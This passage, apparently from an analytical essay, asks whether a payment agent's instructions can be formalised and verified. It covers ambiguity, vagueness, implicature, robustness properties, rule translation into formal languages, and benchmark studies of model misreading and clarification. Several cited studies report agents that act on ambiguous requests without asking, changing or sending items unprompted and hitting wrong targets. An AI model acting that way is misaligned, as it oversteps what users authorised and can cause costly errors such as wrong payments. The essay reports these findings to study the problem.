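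The meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how grammar combines them. A reader can work out whom to pay from "Pay Hartley and Benson but not Marlow" without having seen the sentence before. Logicians can state part of this exactly. For example, "not S" is true just when S is false. No comparable rule turns a picture with a pedestrian into a picture without one. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the meaning of logical words such as "and" and "or" may consist entirely of their relations to other expressions.

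Language also depends on public conventions. English speakers broadly agree on what "refuse" means, whereas what a pedestrian looks like does not depend on agreement. Bender and Koller caution that conventions change and that speakers do not fully share them. Linguists also have competing theories of conventional meaning, so an engineer cannot look up a formal definition of English.

Some fragments of text have only one correct reading. The international standard ISO 8601 writes dates as year, month and day, so "2026-12-11" can only mean 11 December 2026. A programmer can specify the correct reading of every valid date string and prove that a program meets the specification. "11/12/26" is ambiguous because it means 11 December in London and 12 November in New York.

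Account numbers can even reveal some copying errors. An international bank account number contains two check digits. To test the number, software moves its first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a two-digit number, and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. If a clerk or a model gets one digit wrong, the number changes by

d × 10ᵏ

where d is between 1 and 9 and k depends on the digit's position. Since 97 is a prime number that divides neither d nor any power of 10, the remainder must change and the test fails. A wholly random number still passes about once in 97 attempts.

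Suppose the user writes, "Pay for the Hartley job." Hartley could be the supplier, the street where the work took place or the employee in charge of it, and the job may have produced several invoices. No standard defines which records the phrase covers. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) describes the same difficulty for robots that take spoken instructions. It lists seven kinds of clue that identify an object, including its category, its position, its use and what the speakers have already said about it. In one dataset it examines, three people watched the same video of a kitchen task. One wrote "the yellow-handled knife", another wrote "the knife", and the third described the knife as being between the lettuce and the apple. The company could keep a list of nicknames for its jobs, but somebody would have to write it, and users would keep inventing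 new ones.

Even the standard fragments need some interpretation. The string "2026-12-11" specifies a day, but the reader needs a nearby label, such as "payable by", to tell whether it is the due date or the issue date. Check digits show that an account number is well formed, but a fraudster's account number also has valid check digits.

Account numbers work well because an account exists only as a record that a bank keeps under a number, so the bank's own software connects the symbol with the thing. Bender and Koller mention bank accounts as an example of an abstract world that people can talk about. SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote in 1968, could follow English commands about blocks because its code tied the word "block" to objects in a simulated world. In the company's ledger, "row 17" likewise refers to row 17 by construction, but the link between row 17 and Hartley's bill isn't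 guaranteed in this way.

A standard can do the same for pixels. The QR code standard defines how to read the black and white squares and includes enough redundancy to correct some damage. Some invoices carry the payee's account number and the amount in a QR code. A program still has to find the squares in a photograph, but the standard determines what they encode. Having a public standard therefore matters more than whether the input is text or an image.

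### Robustness without sameness of meaning

When engineers cannot define the right output for an image classifier, they often prove a substitute property called robustness. Let x be an image and f(x) the classifier's output. The classifier is robust at x within a distance ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is a numerical measure of how far apart the pixel values of the two images are. The version for text starts from a list of permitted substitutes for each word, such as "bill" for "invoice". If S(x) is the set of all texts that these substitutions can produce from x, the property is

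f(x′) = f(x) for every text x′ in S(x)

For digital inputs, both sets are finite but enormous. A 12-word email with four substitutes for each word has 5¹² versions, about 244 million, so verification software usually calculates limits on the output for the whole set at once.

Both properties can be stated exactly and proved, but neither requires the output to be correct. For example, a reader that classifies every message as an approval satisfies both.

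Both properties also fail to capture sameness of meaning. Adding one word to "I do approve the Hartley payment" gives "I do not approve the Hartley payment", which reverses Dana's decision. The substitution property doesn't cover this pair, because it replaces words and never inserts them. If an engineer extended the set to include every text with one extra word, the property would force the reader to treat both emails alike and so misread one of them. The set would still exclude "Go ahead with Hartley", which expresses the same approval as the first email. The engineer could ban inserting "not", then "never", "hardly" and so on, but the list of bans would then have to record what the words mean.

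Pixel distances do no better. Suppose the email arrives as a scan of 3.9 million pixels, where white counts as 1 and black as 0, and the word "not" occupies 300 black pixels. With ordinary straight-line distance, adding the word moves the image by √300, or about 17. Making the whole page 5% greyer moves it by 0.05 × √3,900,000, or about 99, without changing the message. The scan with the reversed decision is therefore much closer to the original than the harmlessly greyer one. Some engineers instead measure the largest change in any single pixel. That ranks these two changes correctly, but it places the inserted "not" at the same distance as a black speck of dust.

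Bender and Koller describe a test of argument comprehension on which BERT, a language model from 2018, seemed to do surprisingly well. When other researchers added examples that negated one part of the original, BERT's performance fell to chance, because it had relied on superficial word cues. This result doesn't show how well the models of 2026 handle negation, but it does show that a model can score well on a test set without tracking meaning.

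### How often current models misread text and images

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The strictest score estimates the probability that a model answers all four variants in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest score.

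Models were more reliable on text. The nine best scored between 83% and 97% on text-only families, and between 64% and 89% on families with images. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. That figure is high partly because 58% of the questions include an image.

Extra reasoning also helped far less with images. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks and from 63.1% to 83.7% on reasoning and language, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. A likely reason is that a model can keep rereading the exact characters of a question as it reasons, but it cannot reason its way to a detail it never extracted from the image.

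These results support the case for text in general more than the case for ordinary prose. The tasks models did best on include sorting lists and editing strings, which a short program could do. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the highest-scoring model, reached 98.3% on those mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but 88.9% on reasoning and language, slightly below its 90.2% on vision. The reasoning and language group has only 18 families, so the difference from vision could easily be chance. Only three families test implied meaning, the skill closest to judging Dana's reply.

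In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a detail that the question had changed, and so solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. A model could make the same mistake with an email that looks like Dana's usual approval but adds one condition.

Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had already failed, so their scores do not estimate error rates on everyday invoices. People showed the opposite pattern from models, doing best on vision questions (84% correct) and worst on mathematical and algorithmic ones (76%). The models' difficulty with images therefore reflects how current systems work and does not show that images are inherently harder to interpret.

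The evidence is less encouraging for scanned invoices, which fall between the two categories. Reading text in images was among the models' weakest skills in the study by Kelly and colleagues. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, the best score for recognising text content was 45.3%. Before results for GPT-6 Astra were added, all eight models had failed the same 37.2% of those items in each of three runs. A clean printed invoice is probably easier to read than many of these items, but an agent should use the original characters whenever a file contains them.

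However, models do not lag behind people on every visual task. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about the positions of objects in real scenes. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of the questions about relations such as left and right, and people answered 87.2%. On questions about which objects were within a certain distance, the model scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

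### Fewer errors and a formal definition

Such scores don't show that correctness is better defined for text, because a model's error rate is independent of whether a definition exists. Sorting a list has an exact definition, yet GPT-6 Luna, one of the smaller models that Kelly and colleagues tested, scored only 30.0% on the mathematical and algorithmic families. A model might also agree with Dana about her own emails 9,999 times out of 10,000 even though nobody has a formula for approval.

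The standard of correctness in such tests also comes from human judgement. Kelly and colleagues had 251 families of questions in which at least three out of four people could solve the first question. They discarded 115 families after an audit found ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, variants that changed the task or problems with the automatic grader. People had to make these judgements even though the researchers had designed the questions to be simple.

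The difference affects the payment agent's guarantee. If better reading reduces the error rate ε from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, Dalrymple and colleagues' lower bound on safety over 200 payments rises from about 82% to 98%, but ε is still an estimate from past cases. A date reader that has been proved correct eliminates one source of error for dates in the standard format.

Premise 5 is therefore correct as stated, since discreteness alone does not define the correct reading of a string. But premise 4 is too broad, because public standards do define the correct reading of some strings, and engineers can prove that software follows those standards. These strings include much of the information needed for a payment, such as the account number and the date, but not Dana's approval.

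| Respect | Emails and invoices | Camera images | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the input | A finite string of character codes | A finite grid of numbers | Match |
| What gives formal variables their reference | Causes and institutions outside the theory | Causes outside the theory | Largely match |
| Smallest units | Characters of a public writing system | Pixels with no meaning of their own | Differ |
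| Meaning from parts | Grammar supplies rules, as for "not" | No comparable rules | Differ |
| Parts with a standard reading | ISO dates and account numbers | QR codes, but nothing for pedestrians | Differ in extent |
| Robustness property | Same output after listed word substitutions | Same output within a numerical distance | Match, since neither captures sameness of meaning |
| Content without a standard reading | "The Hartley job", Dana's approval | A pedestrian, a traffic cone | Match, since no formal definition exists |
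| Independent check | The writer can explain what they meant | A laser can measure the distance | Differ |
| Reliability of current models | Higher, and extra reasoning helps | Lower on most tests, and extra reasoning helps little | Differ |

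## Ambiguity, missing information and implied meaning in instructions

Public standards define how to read a date or an account number, but no standard covers a sentence like "Pay the supplier invoices that are due this week, but check with Dana before anything large." Before an engineer can write a formal rule for it, somebody has to decide what the user is asking for. A reader can understand every word and still get this wrong, because the sentence leaves out some of what the user wants.

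### Ambiguity and vagueness

An expression is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. Lexical ambiguity comes from a single word. "Due" can mean "payable by a certain date" or simply "owed", so an unpaid bill that was payable by 30 November is still due on 7 December only in the second sense. Structural ambiguity comes from grammar that allows the same words to be grouped in different ways. If the user writes "Pay the invoices from the contractors that Dana approved", Dana may have approved the invoices or the contractors.

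Scope ambiguity concerns logical words such as "not" and "all", when a sentence leaves open which of them applies to the other. "Don't pay all the invoices" can mean either of these:

¬∀x Pay(x)

∀x ¬Pay(x)

Under the upper formula, the agent may pay invoices as long as it leaves at least one unpaid. Under the lower formula, it must not pay any. In reference ambiguity, a pronoun or description could refer to more than one thing, as in "Compare Hartley's bill with Benson's and pay it."

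A vague word has a single meaning with no sharp boundary. Anyone in a small company would call a payment of 50,000 large and a payment of 50 small, but nothing in English makes 5,001 large and 5,000 not. Philosophers illustrate this with the sorites paradox. If 50,000 is large, and taking 1 away from a large payment always leaves a large payment, then after 49,950 subtractions a payment of 50 is large too. Choosing between dictionary meanings does not solve this problem. Whoever put 5,000 in the formal rule chose a threshold that the meaning of "large" does not determine.

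### Missing information

An instruction is underspecified if it lacks information needed to determine what counts as carrying it out. For example, if a company has two bank accounts, a user's instruction to make a payment may not specify which account to use.

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, define this formally. They describe a problem as a set of variables, some constraints that link them, the values already known, and a target variable to solve for. The problem is underspecified if the constraints and known values do not determine the target. In their example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. If x₀ is the number she started with and x₁ the number she ate, then

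y = x₀ − x₁ and x₁ = 1

and nobody can work out y without learning x₀. Ambiguity arises one step earlier, while the reader is still turning words into variables and constraints. An ambiguous sentence produces several different problems, and each of them may have a perfectly good answer.

Whether an instruction is missing information also depends on the situation. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context together do not determine the intended sequence of actions. If the company has only one bank account, the user does not need to specify which account to use.

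### What speakers imply

An implicature is something a speaker conveys beyond the literal content of the words. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners work out implicatures. They assume that the speaker is following a cooperative principle by contributing what the purpose of the conversation requires. Grice divided this principle into maxims of quantity (give as much information as needed and no more), quality (do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear, brief and orderly). When the literal words seem to break a maxim, listeners look for something the speaker could have meant that fits the maxim.

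The instruction to check with Dana works this way:

1. Taken literally, the agent complies if it asks Dana about a large payment and then pays whatever she answers.
2. If her answer made no difference, asking her would be pointless, and the user would have broken the maxim of relation.
3. Nothing suggests that the user is being uncooperative, and the user can expect a reader to reason this far.
4. The user therefore means that the agent should make a large payment only if Dana agrees.

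A speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction. If the user added "but pay even if she objects, because I only want her to know", "check with" would mean "notify". By the maxim of quantity, the instruction also implies that small payments need no check, since a user who wanted Dana to see every payment would have left out "large". The formal rule requiring prior approval for payments above 5,000 relies on both inferences, so an engineer who translated only the literal words would have written a different rule.

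### Cases that nobody considered

Even careful wording can leave doubt about what a rule covers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. It plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this uncertainty in general rules "open texture". He said it arises because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances and so have not decided what they would want in every case. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, someone must weigh the quiet of the park against the child's enjoyment, and that choice makes the rule's original aim more precise.

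Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, objected that even apparently clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. Suppose veterans want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but few people would think the rule was meant to keep it out.

The payment rule also has an open texture, although its symbols are exact. Suppose Dana approves an invoice for 6,000, the agent pays it, and the bank returns the money because the supplier has closed its account. An email then arrives with new account details. The formal rule permits a second payment because an approval for that invoice is on file. The user never considered whether an approval covers a change of account, and a fraudster would send the same email.

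### Two formulas for one sentence

Four phrases in the user's instruction need a decision before anyone can formalise it.

| Phrase | Difficulty | Rival readings | A case that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "due this week" | Lexical ambiguity | Payable between Monday and Sunday, or owed at present | A bill for 700 payable by 30 November |
| "large" | Vagueness | Any threshold from perhaps 3,000 to 10,000 | An invoice for 7,000 |
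| "anything" | Missing information about what to count | One invoice, or everything paid to a supplier that week | Three invoices of about 2,000 from one supplier |
| "check with" | Implicature | Notify Dana, or obtain her approval | Dana has received the message and has not replied |

Even "this week" varies from place to place, because weeks begin on Monday in the ISO 8601 standard and on Sunday in most American calendars. On Monday 7 December 2026, a bill due on Sunday 13 December falls in this week by the ISO standard but in next week by those American calendars.

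The readings of "anything" show how much can depend on one word. If it means a single invoice, the gate's existing formula is correct, since it requires an earlier approval whenever p.amount > 5,000. If it means everything paid to a supplier, the formula becomes

∀p : Payment. T(p) > 5,000 ⇒ ∃a : Approval. a ≺ p ∧ a.invoice = p.invoice

where T(p) is the amount of p plus all earlier payments to the same supplier in the same week. Suppose the supplier Marlow has sent invoices for 2,000, 2,400 and 1,900, and Dana has approved none of them. The agent pays the first two, which brings the total to 4,400. The single-invoice rule permits the third payment because 1,900 is below 5,000. The supplier-total rule forbids it because T(p) is now 6,300.

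Both formulas are well formed, and a gate could enforce either with a sound proof. A company worried about suppliers splitting bills to avoid scrutiny would want the supplier-total rule, but the wording of the sentence does not make that reading more likely.

### Who settles the right reading

The correct reading of an instruction is the one the speaker meant, whereas a pedestrian in a camera image is there regardless of what anyone intended. Premise 4 of the critic's argument, that no formal definition of correctness exists apart from human judgement, is therefore a somewhat weaker objection when applied to instructions. It is true almost by definition, because the agent is trying to follow a person's judgement. Unlike a system interpreting a street scene, the agent can also ask that person what they meant.

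However, the user may not have decided. Someone who writes "anything large" may have no figure in mind and no view about returned payments. If the agent asks, the user then decides for the first time. That decision is still authoritative, but there was no correct answer for the agent to find before the user made it.

The person giving the instruction may also be the wrong one to ask. Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi (2026), in *Mind the Intent Gap*, describe software teams that never fully wrote down their shared intentions because colleagues filled the gaps in conversation. An agent can question the person prompting it, but often somebody in another discipline has the answer. The paper proposes a way of working and has no controlled results yet, though the problem is easy to recognise in an accounts department, where the user may be passing on a limit that the finance director set.

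### How often people disagree about a reading

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, collected 1,645 pairs of English sentences and asked whether the first in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In about a third of the pairs, the answer depends on how the reader interprets one of the sentences. "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if they are married to each other, but not if each is married to someone else.

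Nine crowdworkers judged each ambiguous pair. Their agreement was only 0.12 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers replaced the ambiguous sentences with versions that had a single reading, so most of the disagreement came from the sentences and not from careless or eccentric workers. When the researchers listed the possible readings of a sentence, 93.7% of workers on average accepted all the genuine ones. A user who has only one reading in mind would therefore probably recognise another if the agent spelled it out.

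The researchers chose these sentences for their ambiguity, so the figures do not measure how often ordinary emails are ambiguous. In a sample they sorted by type, implied meaning accounted for 45% of the ambiguities, ahead of word meaning (20%), structure (9%), scope (8%) and reference (3%). GPT-4, then the strongest model they tested, wrote correct disambiguations for 32% of examples, compared with 90% for the disambiguations in the dataset. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result is now of historical interest.

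People disagree about what an instruction means and also about whether it needs clarifying. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of office agents, labelled some of its tasks as ambiguous. Three independent annotators agreed that clarification was needed on 10 of the 13 such tasks they reviewed. This small sample suggests that when a test scores whether an agent asks at the right time, some of its correct answers are open to dispute.

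### Whether agents notice gaps and ask

Early tests found that models often failed to recognise missing information. *QuestBench* presents problems that lack exactly one fact and asks the model to pick, from a list, the question that would supply it. The best models of 2024 and early 2025 scored above 90% on school mathematics but at most 50% on logic and 47% on planning. When Li and colleagues kept only the logic problems that a model could solve with nothing missing, the model's score at picking the question hardly changed, so solving a problem and seeing what it lacks are evidently separate skills. In another test, which mixed complete and incomplete planning problems, three models answered "not sure" in 0.7% to 4.6% of cases, although 41.8% of the problems warranted that answer.

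*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a more realistic setting, using 500 real reports of software problems from which a model had removed much of the detail. The agents could question a simulated user who had the full reports, but they did not ask anything unless their prompt told them to. When the prompt required questions, they solved up to 74% more problems than they did without asking, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full reports. Of the models tested, only Claude Sonnet 4 (89% accuracy) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84%) were good at telling complete reports from stripped ones.

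Newer models still often act on ambiguous requests without asking. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The prompt told them to ask instead of guessing if a request was ambiguous. One task was to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when two emails matched that description. On the 45 ambiguous tasks, the models changed or sent something without asking in 38.8% of runs, ranging from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. The rate was 10.6% when the item stood alone and 76.1% when it belonged to a thread, a series or a group of linked tickets. Invoices from a regular supplier are more like a thread, so an agent might well miss ambiguity in a request about them.

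Whether an agent asks for clarification depends partly on what kind of information is missing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, with 32 versions of each task. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the purpose, how precisely they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents, which ran on smaller or older models, acted in roughly half to four fifths of runs. When they acted, they hit a wrong target or went further than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent. The share of actions that were safe fell from 67.9% to 8.6% as the description of the target went from exact to vague.

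Agents asked more questions as the target became less clear, but their questions did not increase steadily as the purpose became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target is easy to ask about because the agent can see the candidates, whereas a vague purpose gives it nothing definite to ask about. Agents acted almost as often in high-risk versions (64.0%) as in low-risk ones (65.5%). If the payment agent behaves the same way, it will be more likely to ask which Hartley invoice the user means than what counts as "large".

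*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated ambiguous information from missing information. It took 48 computer tasks and made either the goal, the context or the constraints of each ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, ran every version inside four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and context, for a total of 20,160 runs. With full instructions, agents finished the task and obeyed its constraints in 76.5% of runs. When the goal was missing, they finished only 13.8% of tasks. When the constraints were missing, they finished 77.5% of tasks but obeyed the unstated constraints in only 4.7% of runs, and they never did both in the same run.

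That zero is partly a product of the design, since agents can't be expected to follow constraints they were never given. It still matters for safety, because an instruction can look complete when a restriction is missing, as it would have if the user had written only "Pay the supplier invoices that are due this week". Clarification does little for this problem. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question the agents asked had led to full instructions, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% where the constraints were missing. Agents seldom asked questions in three of the four harnesses, with average rates between 8.5% and 10.7%, while the fourth averaged 26.6%.

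A correct result does not show that the agent knew what the user meant, because the agent may have guessed. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that receive first-person images and carry out requests on a website. It reviews 78 successful runs on tasks that called for clarification. In 69 of them, the agent chose the right item even though at least two plausible interpretations still pointed to different items.

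Training can improve on this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone left models either asking about every request or asking questions too vague to recover the missing fact. They trained a model with a reward for useful questions, based on how much the user's reply r raises the probability of the correct answer y to the request x:

log P(y | x, r) − log P(y | x)

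A separate reward teaches the model to ask only when the request is ambiguous. Another trained agent, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of underspecified instructions and chose correctly between asking and proceeding 83.95% of the time. Rewards like the one above need examples with a known correct answer, and a user who has never decided what "large" means cannot supply that answer.

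### Asking, acting on agreement, and guessing

Suppose that on Monday 7 December the company has six open invoices. Five are payable this week: one from Hartley for 900, one from Benson for 12,000, and three from Marlow for 2,000, 2,400 and 1,900. The sixth, from Okafor for 700, was payable by 30 November.

The agent could ask the user to settle all four doubtful phrases before it pays anything. That gives the most reliable result, but the user could review six payments in about the same time. Asking only where the readings lead to different actions on a real invoice takes less of the user's time. Hartley's bill raises no question, and Dana has to be told about Benson's on any reading. That leaves two questions for the user: whether Marlow's invoices count together and whether to pay Okafor. The agent can also use the answers in later weeks.

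Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much asking questions helps agents when instructions lack details. They removed details from tasks that agents could normally complete and gave the agents a tool for consulting a simulated user. On one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of them in their original form, 47% with details removed, and 78% with details removed when it could ask questions. Agents had always failed half of these tasks without the missing detail, so the benefit in ordinary work is probably smaller. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, vague wording such as "the file" could do more harm than deleting the detail, because vague wording often led to confident wrong assumptions, while a deletion could leave a gap the agent noticed.

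Questions also take up the user's attention, and agents ask fewer of them when told that the user is busy. When the prompt described the user as waiting to help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive, it asked fewer than half as many questions (124) and still achieved about two thirds of that gain (16.7 points). A blanket requirement to confirm has a larger downside. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a confirmation policy cut unauthorised actions by 52% to 71% for three models, but it also lowered the rate at which they achieved the user's goal by 13 to 17 percentage points.

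The agent could instead act only where all plausible readings agree. If φ₁, …, φₖ are the formulas for those readings, the gate enforces all of them at once:

φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₖ

A payment that satisfies every rule on the list obeys the rule the user meant, provided that rule is on the list, so nobody has to identify which one it is. The same idea allowed the gate to work with a range that contains an invoice's amount when the exact amount is uncertain.

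With the threshold kept at 5,000, the agent pays Hartley and the first two Marlow invoices. It asks Dana to approve Benson's bill and Marlow's third invoice, which wastes a little of her time if the user meant the threshold to apply to single invoices. If the list also includes a threshold of 3,000, Marlow's second invoice goes to her as well, because the running total has reached 4,400 by then. Each reading added to the list makes the rule safer but sends Dana more work.

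Okafor's bill shows a more serious limit of relying on agreement between readings. Under one reading of "due", the user wants it paid, but under the other the user has not authorised payment. Leaving it unpaid breaks no prohibition, but it may mean a late fee and an unhappy supplier. Agreement between readings works well for rules about what the agent must not do, but it fails when one reading requires an action that another rules out. The agent then has to ask or accept the risk of being wrong.

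A person or a language model also has to decide which readings belong on the list. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that, in one collection of parsed sentences, 5% had at least 650,000 possible analyses once every scope reading was included. No person would consider most of these analyses, so a practical list contains only the plausible readings.

Choosing the most likely reading is fastest. The agent would probably take "anything" to mean a single invoice and "due" to include overdue bills. It would then immediately pay every bill except Benson's and ask Dana only about that one. If the user had meant supplier totals, the agent would have paid 1,900 without the required approval, and the proof would show full compliance with a rule the user didn't intend.

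A simple calculation shows when guessing makes sense. If q is the probability that the likeliest reading is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of a question, the agent should ask when

q × L > c

If the chance of error is 10%, the company puts the loss from an error at 200, and the user's time to answer a question is worth 5, the agent should ask, because the expected loss from not asking is 20. Pu and colleagues endorse this principle but leave the calculation for future work. The chance of error, q, is hard to estimate because an agent that has not noticed the second reading will in effect set it to zero.

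Stating an assumption and carrying on has worked poorly. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search for sources and write research reports. They first compared the opening and final versions of 176 questions that three junior researchers had put to such an agent and then refined. The opening versions lacked limits on scope in 45% of cases, precise terms in 37% and preferences about the answer in 33%. When the team removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions, the agents' citations stayed as accurate, but their answers met the original need less well.

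Agents usually failed to notice that anything was missing. Those that did notice mostly stated an assumption and continued, and in three of four conditions their answers lost more quality than those of agents that had noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues point out that agents may notice only the worst gaps, so the assumptions may not have caused the larger loss. Stating an assumption and continuing is still unsuitable for payments, because a note such as "I took 'large' to mean a single invoice above 5,000" is little use after the money has been sent.

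Developers' own guidance now leans towards inferring what people want. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier account, *our approach to the model spec*, has models follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The version that OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and under human oversight, and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Treating an instruction as strong evidence of what the user wants fits Grice's account better than literal obedience does.

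Such guidance could matter for the returned payment of 6,000. The single-invoice rule and the supplier-total rule both permit the agent to send the money again to the new account, because each requires only an approval of the same invoice. A gate that enforced every reading on the list would let the payment through. A model that took the user's concerns into account might hold the payment and telephone the supplier, but no proof guarantees that it will.

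## Translating instructions into formal rules

Even after the user has clarified every ambiguous phrase, someone still has to translate the rule into a formula. The rule might be "no payment above 5,000 without prior approval", with each invoice counted separately. Proponents of verified agents usually have a language model write the formula and ordinary software check it. People can then inspect the formula, and programs can reason with it.

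Most systems follow the same sequence. A model splits the text into atomic requirements, each containing a single demand. It maps the phrases in each requirement to declared predicates and variables, and builds a formula from them. A parser and a type checker then inspect the formula before a solver, planner or gate uses it.

### The payment rule from sentence to formula

The user's original instruction requires the agent to pay the supplier invoices due this week and to make no payment above 5,000 without prior approval. Separating requirements like these two is harder in a long document. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract requirements from descriptions of three robot jobs, such as delivering coffee. A language model acting as judge rated 81.8%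 of the extracted requirements as full or partial matches to a hand-written one.

The model then looks for a declared symbol for each part of the payment rule.

| Words in the rule | Formal counterpart |
|---|---|
| "payment" | p, of type Payment |
| "above 5,000" | p.amount > 5,000 |
| "approval" | a, of type Approval |
| "prior" | a ≺ p |
| (no words) | a.invoice = p.invoice |
| "no … without" | there is no p that lacks an a |

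Composing these parts gives

¬∃p : Payment. (p.amount > 5,000 ∧ ¬∃a : Approval. (a ≺ p ∧ a.invoice = p.invoice))

In words, there is no payment above 5,000 that lacks an earlier approval for the same invoice. Moving the first "not" inwards turns "there is no payment" into "every payment" and produces the rule that the gate already enforces:

∀p : Payment. p.amount > 5,000 ⇒ ∃a : Approval. a ≺ p ∧ a.invoice = p.invoice

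The parser checks that the brackets close and that every operator has its operands. The type checker checks that > compares two numbers, ≺ compares two events, and both sides of the equation are invoices. It would reject p.amount > "large" or a ≺ 5,000. A solver can then search for a payment history that satisfies the rule. Finding one shows that the rule does not contradict itself.

Now suppose that the model leaves out the condition about the invoice:

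∀p : Payment. p.amount > 5,000 ⇒ ∃a : Approval. a ≺ p

This formula passes the same checks. It is syntactically valid, meaning that it obeys the grammar and types of the formal language, but it is not semantically correct, because it does not express the sentence's intended meaning. It requires only that some approval came before each large payment. If Dana has approved Hartley's bill for 6,000 and refused Benson's for the same amount, the gate lets the agent pay Benson because Hartley's bill was approved.

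The mistake is easy to make because the rule's wording doesn't state the missing condition. Human readers supply it without noticing, since the rule would be nearly useless without it. The mistake is also hard to spot in daily use because the faulty rule is weaker than the right one. It never blocks a payment that the right one would allow, so nobody has a reason to complain until a bad payment goes through.

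### Rules about order, plans and permissions

Different formal languages suit different kinds of rule. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes what must happen over a sequence of moments by adding a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". G φ means φ is true at every moment from now on, and F φ means φ is true now or at some later moment. φ U ψ ("until") means ψ eventually becomes true and φ is true at every moment before that. The weak version, φ W ψ, also allows ψ never to become true, as long as φ stays true forever.

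Basic LTL cannot refer to "every invoice", so the rule needs a copy for each one. Let pay₁₇ mean that the agent pays more than 5,000 on invoice 17, and let ok₁₇ mean that an approval of invoice 17 arrives. The rule for that invoice is

¬pay₁₇ W ok₁₇

Replacing W with U would also require Dana to approve the bill eventually, so an agent that waited for her and paid nothing would break the rule if she never answered.

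PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, describes problems for planning software. A domain file lists the predicates and the possible actions, with each action's conditions and effects. A problem file lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal. In the accounts department, the domain file could allow "pay" only for an invoice that is at most 5,000 or has an approval, and the problem file would list this week's invoices and the goal of paying them. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Classical planners treat the outcome of every action as certain, so a plan that includes "ask Dana" has to assume that she will agree.

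In the policy language Cedar, each request names who is acting, the action, the thing acted on and some context, and the policy permits or denies it. The payment rule could read:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount > 5000 }
unless { resource.approved };
```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does, so another rule has to permit payments in general. Because Cedar evaluates each request separately, the policy can express "prior" only as a field that is already true when the request arrives. The field belongs to the invoice, so Hartley's approval can't be used for Benson's bill. If the schema had attached the field to the agent making the payment, the same policy would again allow that mistake.

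### Breaking the translation into pieces

Several designs divide the translation into parts to make a wrong formula less likely. nl2spec, an open-source tool that Cosler and colleagues released in 2023, shows the user which fragment of the sentence produced which part of the LTL formula. The user can add, delete or edit these pairs, and the model then recomposes the formula. This helps the user catch a fragment paired with the wrong formula. It would help less with the faulty payment rule, where every pair looks right and no fragment corresponds to the missing condition. Dantas and colleagues conclude from their survey that semantic errors persist even with such interactive tools when requirements are novel or ambiguous.

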